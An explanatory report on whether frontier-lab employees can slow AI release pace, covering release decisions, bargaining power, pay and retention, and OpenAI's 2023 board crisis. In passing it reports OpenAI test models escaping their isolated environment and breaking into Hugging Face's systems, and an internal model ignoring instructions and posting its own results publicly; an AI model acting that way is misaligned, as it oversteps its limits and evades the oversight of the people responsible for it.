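# Can employees slow a frontier AI lab? Staff pressure, release pace and company governance

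## How a lab decides to release a model, and where employees come in

A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best-known examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such a company may employ several thousand people, but it depends on a much smaller group of researchers and engineers who know how to train its models. Employees of technology companies have at times changed what their employers build and whom they sell it to. It is harder to say whether employees of a frontier lab can also change its release pace, meaning how soon and how often it makes more capable models available outside the company. That depends partly on who makes which decisions between the start of training and release.

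### From training to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale in September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published a good deal about the steps leading to its release.

Training has two main phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of it. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Researchers typically propose and design the training runs, engineers keep them running, and senior leaders decide which of the large ones get computing power. Leaders can also stop a run. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Astra was not involved, but the incident affected its training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*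 (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August.

Some employees can also stop a run. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. Management has delegated this power over training only for emergencies, and a researcher cannot use it simply because they think the whole programme is moving too fast.

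The next step is internal deployment, in which employees use a model for practical work before its public release, if it is released at all. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. Internal deployment affects a lab's speed because labs now use earlier models to help build new ones. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The same article describes how OpenAI withdrew an internal model that had ignored instructions and posted its own test results on the public internet, then returned it to use after researchers improved the safeguards. One employee approved of the withdrawal even though it came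 "at expense to internal acceleration".

Hardly anyone outside the company could have forced that withdrawal. California's SB 53, the only state AI safety law in effect at the time, requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to file reports with a state office. It sets no minimum standard for those practices, and Transformer found that the state could not force a company to act on the reports' contents.

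Safety testing runs alongside both stages. Most labs have a safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training, internal use or release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists among the shared features a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well.

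On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical capability in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was slowing the model's development and pausing internal activities that fell short of stricter security rules. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also evaluated the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

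The employees who run such tests have quiet influence because their findings determine which rules apply, but they do not control their own position. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The launch decision comes next. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. Other labs differ in the details, but broadly, employees prepare the decision, executives make it and directors supervise.

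OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, initially to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users over the following days. Later that month, it withheld Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within the scope of what users had authorised.

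### What "slowing down" can mean

People who want a lab to slow down may be asking for a later release, a later or smaller training run, or less internal use of the lab's models. Slowing one of these does not necessarily slow the others.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic delayed training and limited internal use of new models while it continued to release products. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) noted that smaller-scale research continued in the meantime. Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making the next one more capable, though safety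 and security work may go ahead. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, pointed out that Anthropic had released new models on 22 September and 9 November, and that only a hold on general release of some newer models affected what customers could buy.

The likely effects of these measures also differ. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled them in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) and estimated that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland estimated that the 14-day wait would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development.

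The two figures are not fully comparable, because the six-week delay happens once and the waiting period recurs with every new model. Both also come from a quantitative model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the figure for pretraining is a little too low. Still, the reason for the gap is plausible. While a big run is delayed, researchers keep improving their methods, so the company recovers much of the lost time. A waiting period keeps those researchers from using the new model to work faster.

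Delaying a model's release protects the public from its misuse, but the company can still use the model to build the next one. Employees who win a later launch date might therefore have little effect on the pace of training.

The three kinds of delay also differ in who can observe them. Anyone can see that a product has not appeared. But as Tech Trenches pointed out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining. The company alone also decides when its safety work is good enough to proceed. The commentary still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. OpenAI took at least ten weeks to disclose the internal model's unauthorised posting. Only a company's employees, and any outside evaluators it lets in, are in a position to know whether a promised delay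 in training or internal use is taking place.

### Who holds which power

The chief executive runs the company day to day, and so decides which projects get people, money and computing power. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and approves the largest decisions. Investors supply the capital. In an ordinary company the shareholders also elect the board, but a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's.

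It is unclear from Anthropic's experience whether investors would punish a slower pace. Its shares had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the training delay, and they closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock on the same day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

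Employees' contracts give them no vote on strategy. Many own shares, which give them a financial interest in the company's growth. If those shares carry votes, employees also have a small say as shareholders.

### Voice, exit and the forms of pressure

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of where staff pressure comes from. Members of an organisation who object to what it does can use voice, which means trying to change it from within, or exit, which means leaving. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied this idea to AI researchers and combined it with bargaining power, the ability to harm the other side if it refuses a demand while avoiding or withstanding harm to oneself. Staff who use voice therefore put pressure on management only if ignoring them would harm the company.

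In practice employee pressure takes these forms:

- Objection inside the company goes to a manager, a safety team or a staff meeting, and the public may never hear of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes escalation by employees among the ways the company detects safety incidents.
- A petition puts numbers behind an objection, as when some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract.
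- Refusal of a task leaves the employee in the job and the manager looking for somebody else to do that piece of work.
- A strike stops the work of a whole group at once. About 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day in November 2018 over sexual harassment.
- Disclosure takes information to regulators or the press, who can apply pressure that the employee cannot.
- Resignation withdraws one person's labour and may free that person to speak, unless a non-disclosure agreement stands in the way.
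- A mass threat to resign warns that much of the staff will leave together unless the company gives way, as OpenAI's staff did in November 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive.

The last of these is voice that gets its force from the possibility of exit. Many of the milder forms work the same way, because a manager who receives a petition will wonder how many of the signatories might leave.

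Employees who leave one lab often join another, and their choice of employer can also influence the labs they turn down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. By this account, those companies almost always took more interest in the practices afterward. Amodei stands to benefit from this story, but the mechanism is credible wherever labs compete for the same few people.

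### The argument in four steps

The strongest claims for employee influence over pace rest on a chain of reasoning that runs as follows:

1. A board or chief executive has the legal power to set the pace.
2. Carrying out any decision needs staff.
3. Staff support therefore decides which leader prevails when leaders disagree.
4. The leader who prevails sets the pace.

The second step is the easiest to support, and it applies equally to slowing down and speeding up. To strengthen its safety work, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees out of teams such as pretraining and reinforcement learning, and was moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reported. OpenAI's stricter security rules took substantial engineering work, so a chief executive could not have achieved either change by order alone.

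The third step is more doubtful. A company can need staff without needing any particular employee, so the inference holds only if enough people act together and the company cannot replace them in time. Belfield describes AI employees as veto players, people who must agree before a change can happen. He had military work in mind, where employees could block something new by declining to take it up. Slowing the pace would require more of them, because training the next model is already the company's main business. Those who object would have to refuse to work on it, perhaps repeatedly, while colleagues carried on.

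Even where the third step holds, it concerns only who leads. Staff may back a leader out of trust, friendship or an interest in the share price, and that leader may then choose a pace that many of them dislike, or have little choice because of competition. The four steps also don't favour slowness, since employees can use the same power to push for faster releases if most of them want that.

People hold three views on how employees can influence a release. One is that scarce researchers have the most leverage, because a lab cannot train its next model without them and cannot quickly replace them. Another is that staff loyalty mostly strengthens the chief executive, because employees tend to side with the chief executive when a board tries to intervene. The third is that only formal powers set out in law, charter, contract or written policy are binding, and employee pressure works only as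 long as the people who hold those powers choose to heed it.

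## The case that scarce researchers hold the strongest lever

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of DeepMind, advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose results they disagreed with. Hassabis said there were not enough researchers to go around, so "researchers individually have a lot of power". Belfield's 2020 paper on AI activism opens with this remark. The remark carries some weight as evidence because Hassabis was an employer and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the power of staff. But Hassabis was talking about which companies researchers should work for. Anyone who argues that scarcity gives researchers the strongest lever also has to show that it gives them a say in what a company does once they have joined it.

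### Belfield's two frameworks

Belfield asked how AI researchers had changed some company and government policies between 2013 and 2019, and whether they could continue to do so. One framework treats them as an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and want similar policies. The nuclear scientists and strategists who influenced the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are a standard example.

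Belfield lists five conditions, taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross, under which such experts tend to persuade. First, the issue is uncertain and prominent. Second, the experts have access to decision-makers and understand what other parties want. Third, the field has "policy coherence", which roughly means that it has respected data, concerns technical systems and fits the norms of existing institutions. Fourth, the experts step in at an early or technical stage of the decision. Fifth, they are credible and more united than their opponents.

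Belfield judged that AI researchers broadly met all five, but expected their opportunity for influence to shrink as the subject lost its novelty and became more political. Belfield was least sure that they would stay united, especially over military work.

Safety researchers who argue for a later launch are well placed by these standards. They produce much of the relevant data, can reach executives, and speak up before the decision is final. It is less clear whether they are more united than the colleagues who want to ship the product.

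The other framework treats researchers as workers bargaining with an employer. Belfield took its five conditions from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, who study the relative power of employers and unions.

| Condition | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | Belfield's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The company's products | Favours staff: products need constant upkeep, and consumer companies fear bad publicity | Little change |
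| The structure of bargaining | Favours employers: few staff have a union, and many have signed non-disclosure agreements | Little change, unless outside groups offer legal or financial help |
| How the company produces | Favours staff: replacements are hard to find, and a skeleton crew cannot do the work | May weaken if work shifts from research to implementation |
| The wider economy | Favours staff: demand for researchers exceeds supply | Uncertain: supply will grow, but demand may grow as fast |
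| Commitment to collective action | Fairly strong: in a small UK survey, 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, against 5% of all tech workers | Uncertain: newcomers may not share the same culture |

Belfield saw the balance of supply and demand and the unity of researchers as the main open questions. Pay since then suggests that demand has stayed ahead of supply, but unity looks weaker. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) builds on Belfield's account. It still regards AI workers as powerful, but notes that their resistance seems to have lessened in recent years. Reis was mainly concerned with military and government contracts, so this is only indirect evidence about release pace, but it suggests that staff can have bargaining power for years without using it.

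### The Brookings argument

The fullest statement of this view is *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay from the start of Donald Trump's second term. Its author is a venture capitalist who had invested in AI for more than a decade and therefore knows the labs well but is hardly neutral about them.

The author attributes this leverage to supply and demand. Thousands of people could do most jobs at an ordinary technology company, but an "accomplished AI technologist" once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Losing staff is therefore "potentially fatal" for a lab. The work is closer to science than to ordinary programming, because teams have to run larger clusters of chips than anyone has managed before and need a deep grasp of the mathematics. The relevant doctorate takes years to earn, so a lab cannot quickly fix a shortage by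 hiring. The author also thinks most of a lab's value comes from extending what the best models can do, which very few people know how to do.

The figure of 100 is one person's undated remark, and the author accepts that the number has since grown, but recruiters in China give similar figures. In 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a headhunter estimates that about 200 people in the country can lead large-scale pretraining, and a ByteDance recruiter describes a 2024 target list of a few hundred. Researchers there speak of a "recipe": the model size, data mix, training route and many tricks that a team learns from expensive failures. They can learn it only at the few companies with enough chips. When somebody who knows the recipe leaves, a rival gains that knowledge.

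Each time a researcher moves to another company, the knowledge spreads and becomes less scarce. According to the Chinese report, no company can then keep its lead for long. A researcher who is nearly irreplaceable this year may have many equals in two years.

The Brookings essay also concedes that a single employee may be unable to stop the release of a model they consider too risky. It notes that leaders control the budgets, and that one training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Some people have already resigned after finding that they could not change their company's direction, and others will take their place, "often with similar ideas". The essay therefore urges staff to organise and to ask for formal structures, such as an elected representative on the board. These concessions are hard to reconcile with its claim that a small number of committed employees is enough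 to influence development. A few people can affect how their colleagues build a model, but to delay its launch against the wishes of management, they would need to make refusing them damaging to the company.

### A simple bargaining model

How expensive can be written as an inequality. Suppose a group of employees threatens to leave unless management delays a launch. A management that cares only about cost grants the delay when

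p × n × L > D

where p is the chance that the employees carry out the threat, n is the number who would leave, L is the cost to the company of losing each one, and D is the cost of the delay. The left side is the loss that management should expect if it refuses.

In this invented example, a one-month delay would cost the company $1 billion. Ten safety researchers threaten to resign. Management thinks there is a 50% chance that they would follow through, and each departure would cost $20 million. A hundred people who train the models make the same threat. Management thinks there is only a 20% chance that they would follow through, but each departure would cost $100 million.

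- Ten safety researchers: 0.5 × 10 × $20 million = $100 million, so management refuses.
- A hundred people who train the models: 0.2 × 100 × $100 million = $2 billion, so management grants the delay.

The ten would fail even if management were certain they would leave, because the loss would be $200 million. The hundred would succeed as long as management put the chance of their leaving above 10%. But if they wanted a six-month delay and it cost $6 billion, they would need to convince management that the chance was above 60%, and they could not win a delay of more than ten months even if all of them were certain to leave.

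The inequality leaves out several things. L probably rises with the number who leave, since a team can cover for two missing colleagues but not for forty. That helps large groups, although they are also harder to hold together. Management can lower p by giving a few key people pay rises, or lower L by starting to recruit replacements as soon as it hears of discontent. It may also fear that one concession will invite more demands, which raises D.

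D can also fall if a launch might cause an expensive accident, because a delay saves the company some of that expected cost. Ten safety researchers may therefore achieve more by persuading executives of the danger than by using their bargaining power and threatening to resign. Persuasion of this kind is the subject of Belfield's first framework.

The invented $1 billion is plausible for a large lab. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, thezvi gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $5.6 billion a month. A loss of $1 billion would be a little under a fifth of that monthly revenue. OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic’s S-1*, quotes the company's disclosure that over 80% of the quarter's revenue came from model versions released in the previous six months. A delay would lose only part of this revenue, because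 customers would keep buying the existing models, though some would switch if a rival had something better. A pause would also save little, since Anthropic has committed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel.

The short commercial life of models also makes researchers more valuable, because a company that has to replace its main products every few months cannot do without the people who make them. A short product life therefore raises both L and D, and scarcity alone does not determine which is larger.

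### Pay, poaching and retention

The closest thing to a market price for L is what rivals will pay. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading researchers up to $100 million to join its new superintelligence lab. 宁 (2026) recounts in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed Meta was making large offers and called them cheap relative to the value at stake, while a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size. 宁 argues that companies bid according to what they would lose if a competitor got the person, which is close to the definition of L. But 宁 also thinks the premium belongs to whichever job is currently the bottleneck, and would disappear if the bottleneck moved.

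Pay is high even for employees who aren't star researchers. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Wilkins's *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much*. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel in one quarter of 2026, nearly two-thirds of it in stock. But personnel took only about 15% of the company's revenue over the first nine months of the year, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. A lab in that position can afford to pay generously for anyone it really wants to keep.

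Two firms that track careers through public data have measured how well the labs retain staff. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire for employees hired between 2021 and early 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports Zeki Data's analysis of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

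| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 |

Zeki's ratio for DeepMind covers the third quarter of 2026, and the one for Meta covers 2025. The values depend heavily on who is counted. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that SignalFire's own ratio for Anthropic, which covers engineers, was only 2.68 in August 2025. 宁 cites another dataset in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

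Many researchers do leave, but most of these labs hire faster than they lose people. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported from the filing that Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. 宁 puts the median tenure of its researchers at 0.8 years, which probably reflects rapid hiring more than rapid turnover. Recent arrivals therefore did much of the research during the company's fastest growth.

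Totals like these could hide the loss of a few crucial people. DeepMind has lost such people, including 13 of the 29 researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the structure of proteins. So has Meta, where only three of the 14 researchers who wrote the first Llama paper remained by August 2025. These losses hurt, and Meta paid enormous sums to rebuild, but both companies had other sources of income and still run large AI programmes.

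Small labs are more vulnerable than large ones to losing staff. Thinking Machines, a startup led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, lost four co-founders within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that young labs like it struggle to match the largest companies' cash offers. Staff may therefore have the most leverage at small labs, which have the least effect on the overall pace.

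Equity complicates the threat to leave. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its employees held a combined stake of about $232 billion at the offer price, or roughly $44 million each on average, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Individual holdings vary widely, as do estimates of how many employees are millionaires. Somebody with that much money can afford to resign on principle. But most of Anthropic's restricted stock units (promises of shares) vest over four years, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, so anyone who leaves early forfeits some. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what leaving could cost them, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100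 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reported. In the model, unvested shares lower p. This effect should weaken for early employees as their awards vest and the company lifts its limits on selling.

### Are safety staff as hard to replace?

The figures published by Zeki and SignalFire do not separate safety researchers from the people who make models more capable. Zeki sorts people by job title, and a "research scientist" or "member of technical staff" could do either kind of work. The $20 million and $100 million in the example above are therefore guesses.

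Researchers who can lead large training runs arguably have much more leverage over a lab than safety researchers do. A company can keep selling its existing models after a safety researcher leaves. It can also move engineers from other teams into safety work, as Anthropic did in autumn 2026. Moving a safety specialist to lead a large training run may be harder.

A lab that follows its safety framework cannot release a model until somebody has tested it and checked the safeguards. If the people who know how to do this leave together, the launch may slip whether or not management agrees to a delay. The effect of their departure therefore depends on how strictly the lab follows its own rules, and would be much smaller at a company willing to skip or simplify the tests.

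Safety staff who resign may also prompt others to leave. Mint reported that Anthropic credits its commitment to safety as one of the reasons people choose to work there, so a public resignation by its safety researchers could unsettle the people who train its models. In the example of the ten researchers, if twenty of those who train the models would follow them out, the expected loss rises from $100 million to $1.1 billion, and management should grant the one-month delay. Most of the ten researchers' leverage would then come from colleagues who had made no demand themselves.

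### From pay and projects to launch dates

Researchers who can win huge pay packages do not necessarily have the same power over release pace. Using the same invented figures, if one person who trains the models has a 20% chance of leaving and their departure would cost the company $100 million, the expected loss is $20 million. That justifies a very large pay rise, but it is only 2% of the cost of a one-month delay. Management can also give one person a raise in private, whereas a later launch affects every employee and customer. A rival's offer makes a threat to leave over pay believable because the researcher could earn more there, but no rival can offer a later launch at the company the researcher left.

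Management sometimes refuses staff even on pay. In 2025, Dario Amodei declined to match Meta's offers, arguing that a few people should not earn ten times as much as equally skilled colleagues. At least two engineers reportedly left for Meta, but Amodei said others "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". If staff stay because they believe in the company, its chief executive has less to fear from threats to quit.

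Choice of projects bears more directly on pace. Axios found that top researchers care about computing power and influence over what gets built, as well as money. DeepMind shows that this influence is limited when people act separately. As Google tried to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, it organised the lab more tightly around its Gemini models, and in 2025 the lab made it harder to publish some research. Many researchers had joined to do open-ended science. One former engineer told Nolan that people who thought they were joining a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". According to Zeki, DeepMind made about 12 hires for every departure in the second quarter of 2023 and about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, yet the lab kept its commercial focus.

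This case is an imperfect test of the bargaining model. The departing researchers made no joint demand that management could accept or refuse, and they had other reasons to leave, including cash offers and the chance to own shares in a company about to list. Some were frustrated that Google was not doing better in the AI race, which does not suggest they wanted slower releases. Still, the case shows that a lab can lose many scarce researchers without giving them what they wanted.

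Employees who own shares also pay part of D themselves. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price costs an employee with an average stake about $440,000. The company seems aware of the problem. *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One anonymous and unverified candidate replied that they would not be happy.

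## The case that staff loyalty strengthens the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Nearly all of the staff threatened to resign together unless the board brought him back. Within two days they had most of what they wanted, and Altman had his job back by the 22nd. DeepMind's researchers, by contrast, left one at a time and made no joint demand.

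People who think that staff loyalty mostly strengthens the chief executive rely on this case more than on any other. It is unusually well documented because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and many of the main participants had to testify. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, and Musk plans to appeal. The jurors were judging Musk's claims, so they did not have to decide whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

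### Why the board acted

In 2023 a nonprofit with a six-member board controlled OpenAI's commercial arm. Three of the directors worked at the company: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent. Under the bylaws a majority could remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Investors could not remove directors. McCauley testified that she had understood OpenAI to be "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

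The case against Altman came largely from senior employees. Sutskever had considered removing him for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible while most directors were friendly to Altman. Three directors left in 2023. The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

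In testimony reported by Fortune (2026), Toner described the board's reason as "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause". McCauley gave a similar account and added that senior leaders had brought concerns to the board. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation that drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

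Altman disputes this. ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board". He also criticised how the directors had removed him.

### The five days

At about noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the board dismissed Altman on a video call. He had learned of the decision no more than ten minutes earlier. In its public statement, the board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it and gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, received little notice. The directors also removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive.

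Brockman resigned from the company within hours, and three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned. Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover. McCauley testified that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup."

By Saturday several investors, including Microsoft and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, were pressing for Altman's return. According to press reports, the directors agreed in principle to resign and bring him back, but let the deadline pass. That weekend they also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalls that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were more open to it. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

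On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, who had replaced Altman as interim chief executive, was by then trying to rehire him, and two other executives were pushing for a new board. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, after two other candidates reportedly turned them down. He was the second interim chief executive in three days. Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman to lead a new AI research team, together with Brockman and the three researchers who had left on Friday.

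The staff letter came out on Monday 20 November. Its signatories threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board stepped down. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

The two sides reached a settlement late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him on an interim board, with Taylor as chair. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman accepted an internal investigation. The signatories had therefore won the return of their chief executive and the departure of three of the four directors who had dismissed him.

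### How many people signed

The usual figure for how many employees signed is 745 of 770, or 97%. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, gives a compatible, rounder figure of more than 700 of about 770. By either count, more than nine in ten signed.

Altman and Murati knew about the employees' letter before the board received it. The Verge Today (2026) reported that court exhibits included 78 text messages between them, and in one Altman asked whether it was time to send the letter to the directors. Murati, who was the first to sign it, thought it "wouldn't matter". The staff may well have been sincere, but their revolt had help from the company's most senior managers, which ordinary employees who object to a management decision rarely have.

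### Why the directors believed the threat

In the bargaining model from the previous section, management should concede when p × n × L, the loss it expects from departures, is greater than D, the cost of the concession. The share sale that OpenAI was preparing valued the company at about $86 billion, or about $115 million for each of the 745 signatories. Some of that value lay in contracts and software and would have survived their departure, so $115 million is an upper limit on L. Even if half of the company's value would have survived, a 20% chance of a mass resignation implied an expected loss of $8.6 billion.

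The chance was probably well above 20%, because the signatories had somewhere to go. According to Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Nadella testified that Microsoft never demanded Altman's reinstatement but did prepare to hire him and other OpenAI staff if necessary. Microsoft could employ a whole team at once, and it already supplied the computing power that OpenAI's researchers used. Other companies were recruiting too. Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian article based on Forbes's coverage, reports that Murati feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI. She planned to hold the company together partly by rallying staff around Microsoft and Salesforce.

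Shares normally discourage people from leaving, but in a mass resignation they can have the opposite effect. A hypothetical employee whose shares would fetch $2 million in the coming sale may give up a good deal of money by resigning with ten colleagues, because the company would survive. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in 2024, allowed it to cancel the equity of departing employees who refused to sign them. If 700 colleagues resign, the shares may be worth very little even to those who stay. Each signature therefore reduced what the next person stood to lose by signing the letter or carrying out its threat to resign.

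However, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had a duty to its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, so they were not supposed to measure the loss in money. At one meeting, executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. A director who believes that will not be swayed by the loss of staff, however large.

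Microsoft's offer weakened that position. Frontier AI development might have slowed for a while if the staff had scattered, but if they had moved to Microsoft together, they would have carried on with much the same work at a company where no nonprofit board could dismiss anyone. In that case, a board that wanted restraint would have lost its company without slowing development.

Investors could not vote the directors out, but they added to the pressure on the board because OpenAI depended on them for money and chips. The directors had also given the staff little reason to take their side. An internal memo stated that the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance", and Shear denied that disagreements were the cause. The charge against Altman remained serious but vague, and most employees hardly knew the directors who had made it, while many knew him well.

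Murati could have filled some of that gap. She had given Sutskever much of his evidence. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that she later told the court Altman would be "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she pressed the board to give fuller reasons. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much she had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own stance would shape the outcome.

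In her own account, Murati was less passive. Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’* quotes her as saying that the directors' handling of the dismissal "caused complete and utter chaos", and that she did not think they had followed a trustworthy process. At a conference in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not moved quickly to prevent it. In both accounts, Murati did not tell the employees why the board had acted.

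### Why people signed

The popular explanation is loyalty to Altman, and no doubt many employees did admire him. Four senior people resigned on the first day, before there was any letter or any offer from Microsoft. But the two signatories whose reasons are best known, Murati and Sutskever, signed because they feared for the company, and both had told the board that Altman was untrustworthy. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," Sutskever testified, as quoted in CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, places his change of mind after Microsoft's offer and the threats to quit. If that order is right, the threats helped to persuade Sutskever, who was one of the directors they were aimed at.

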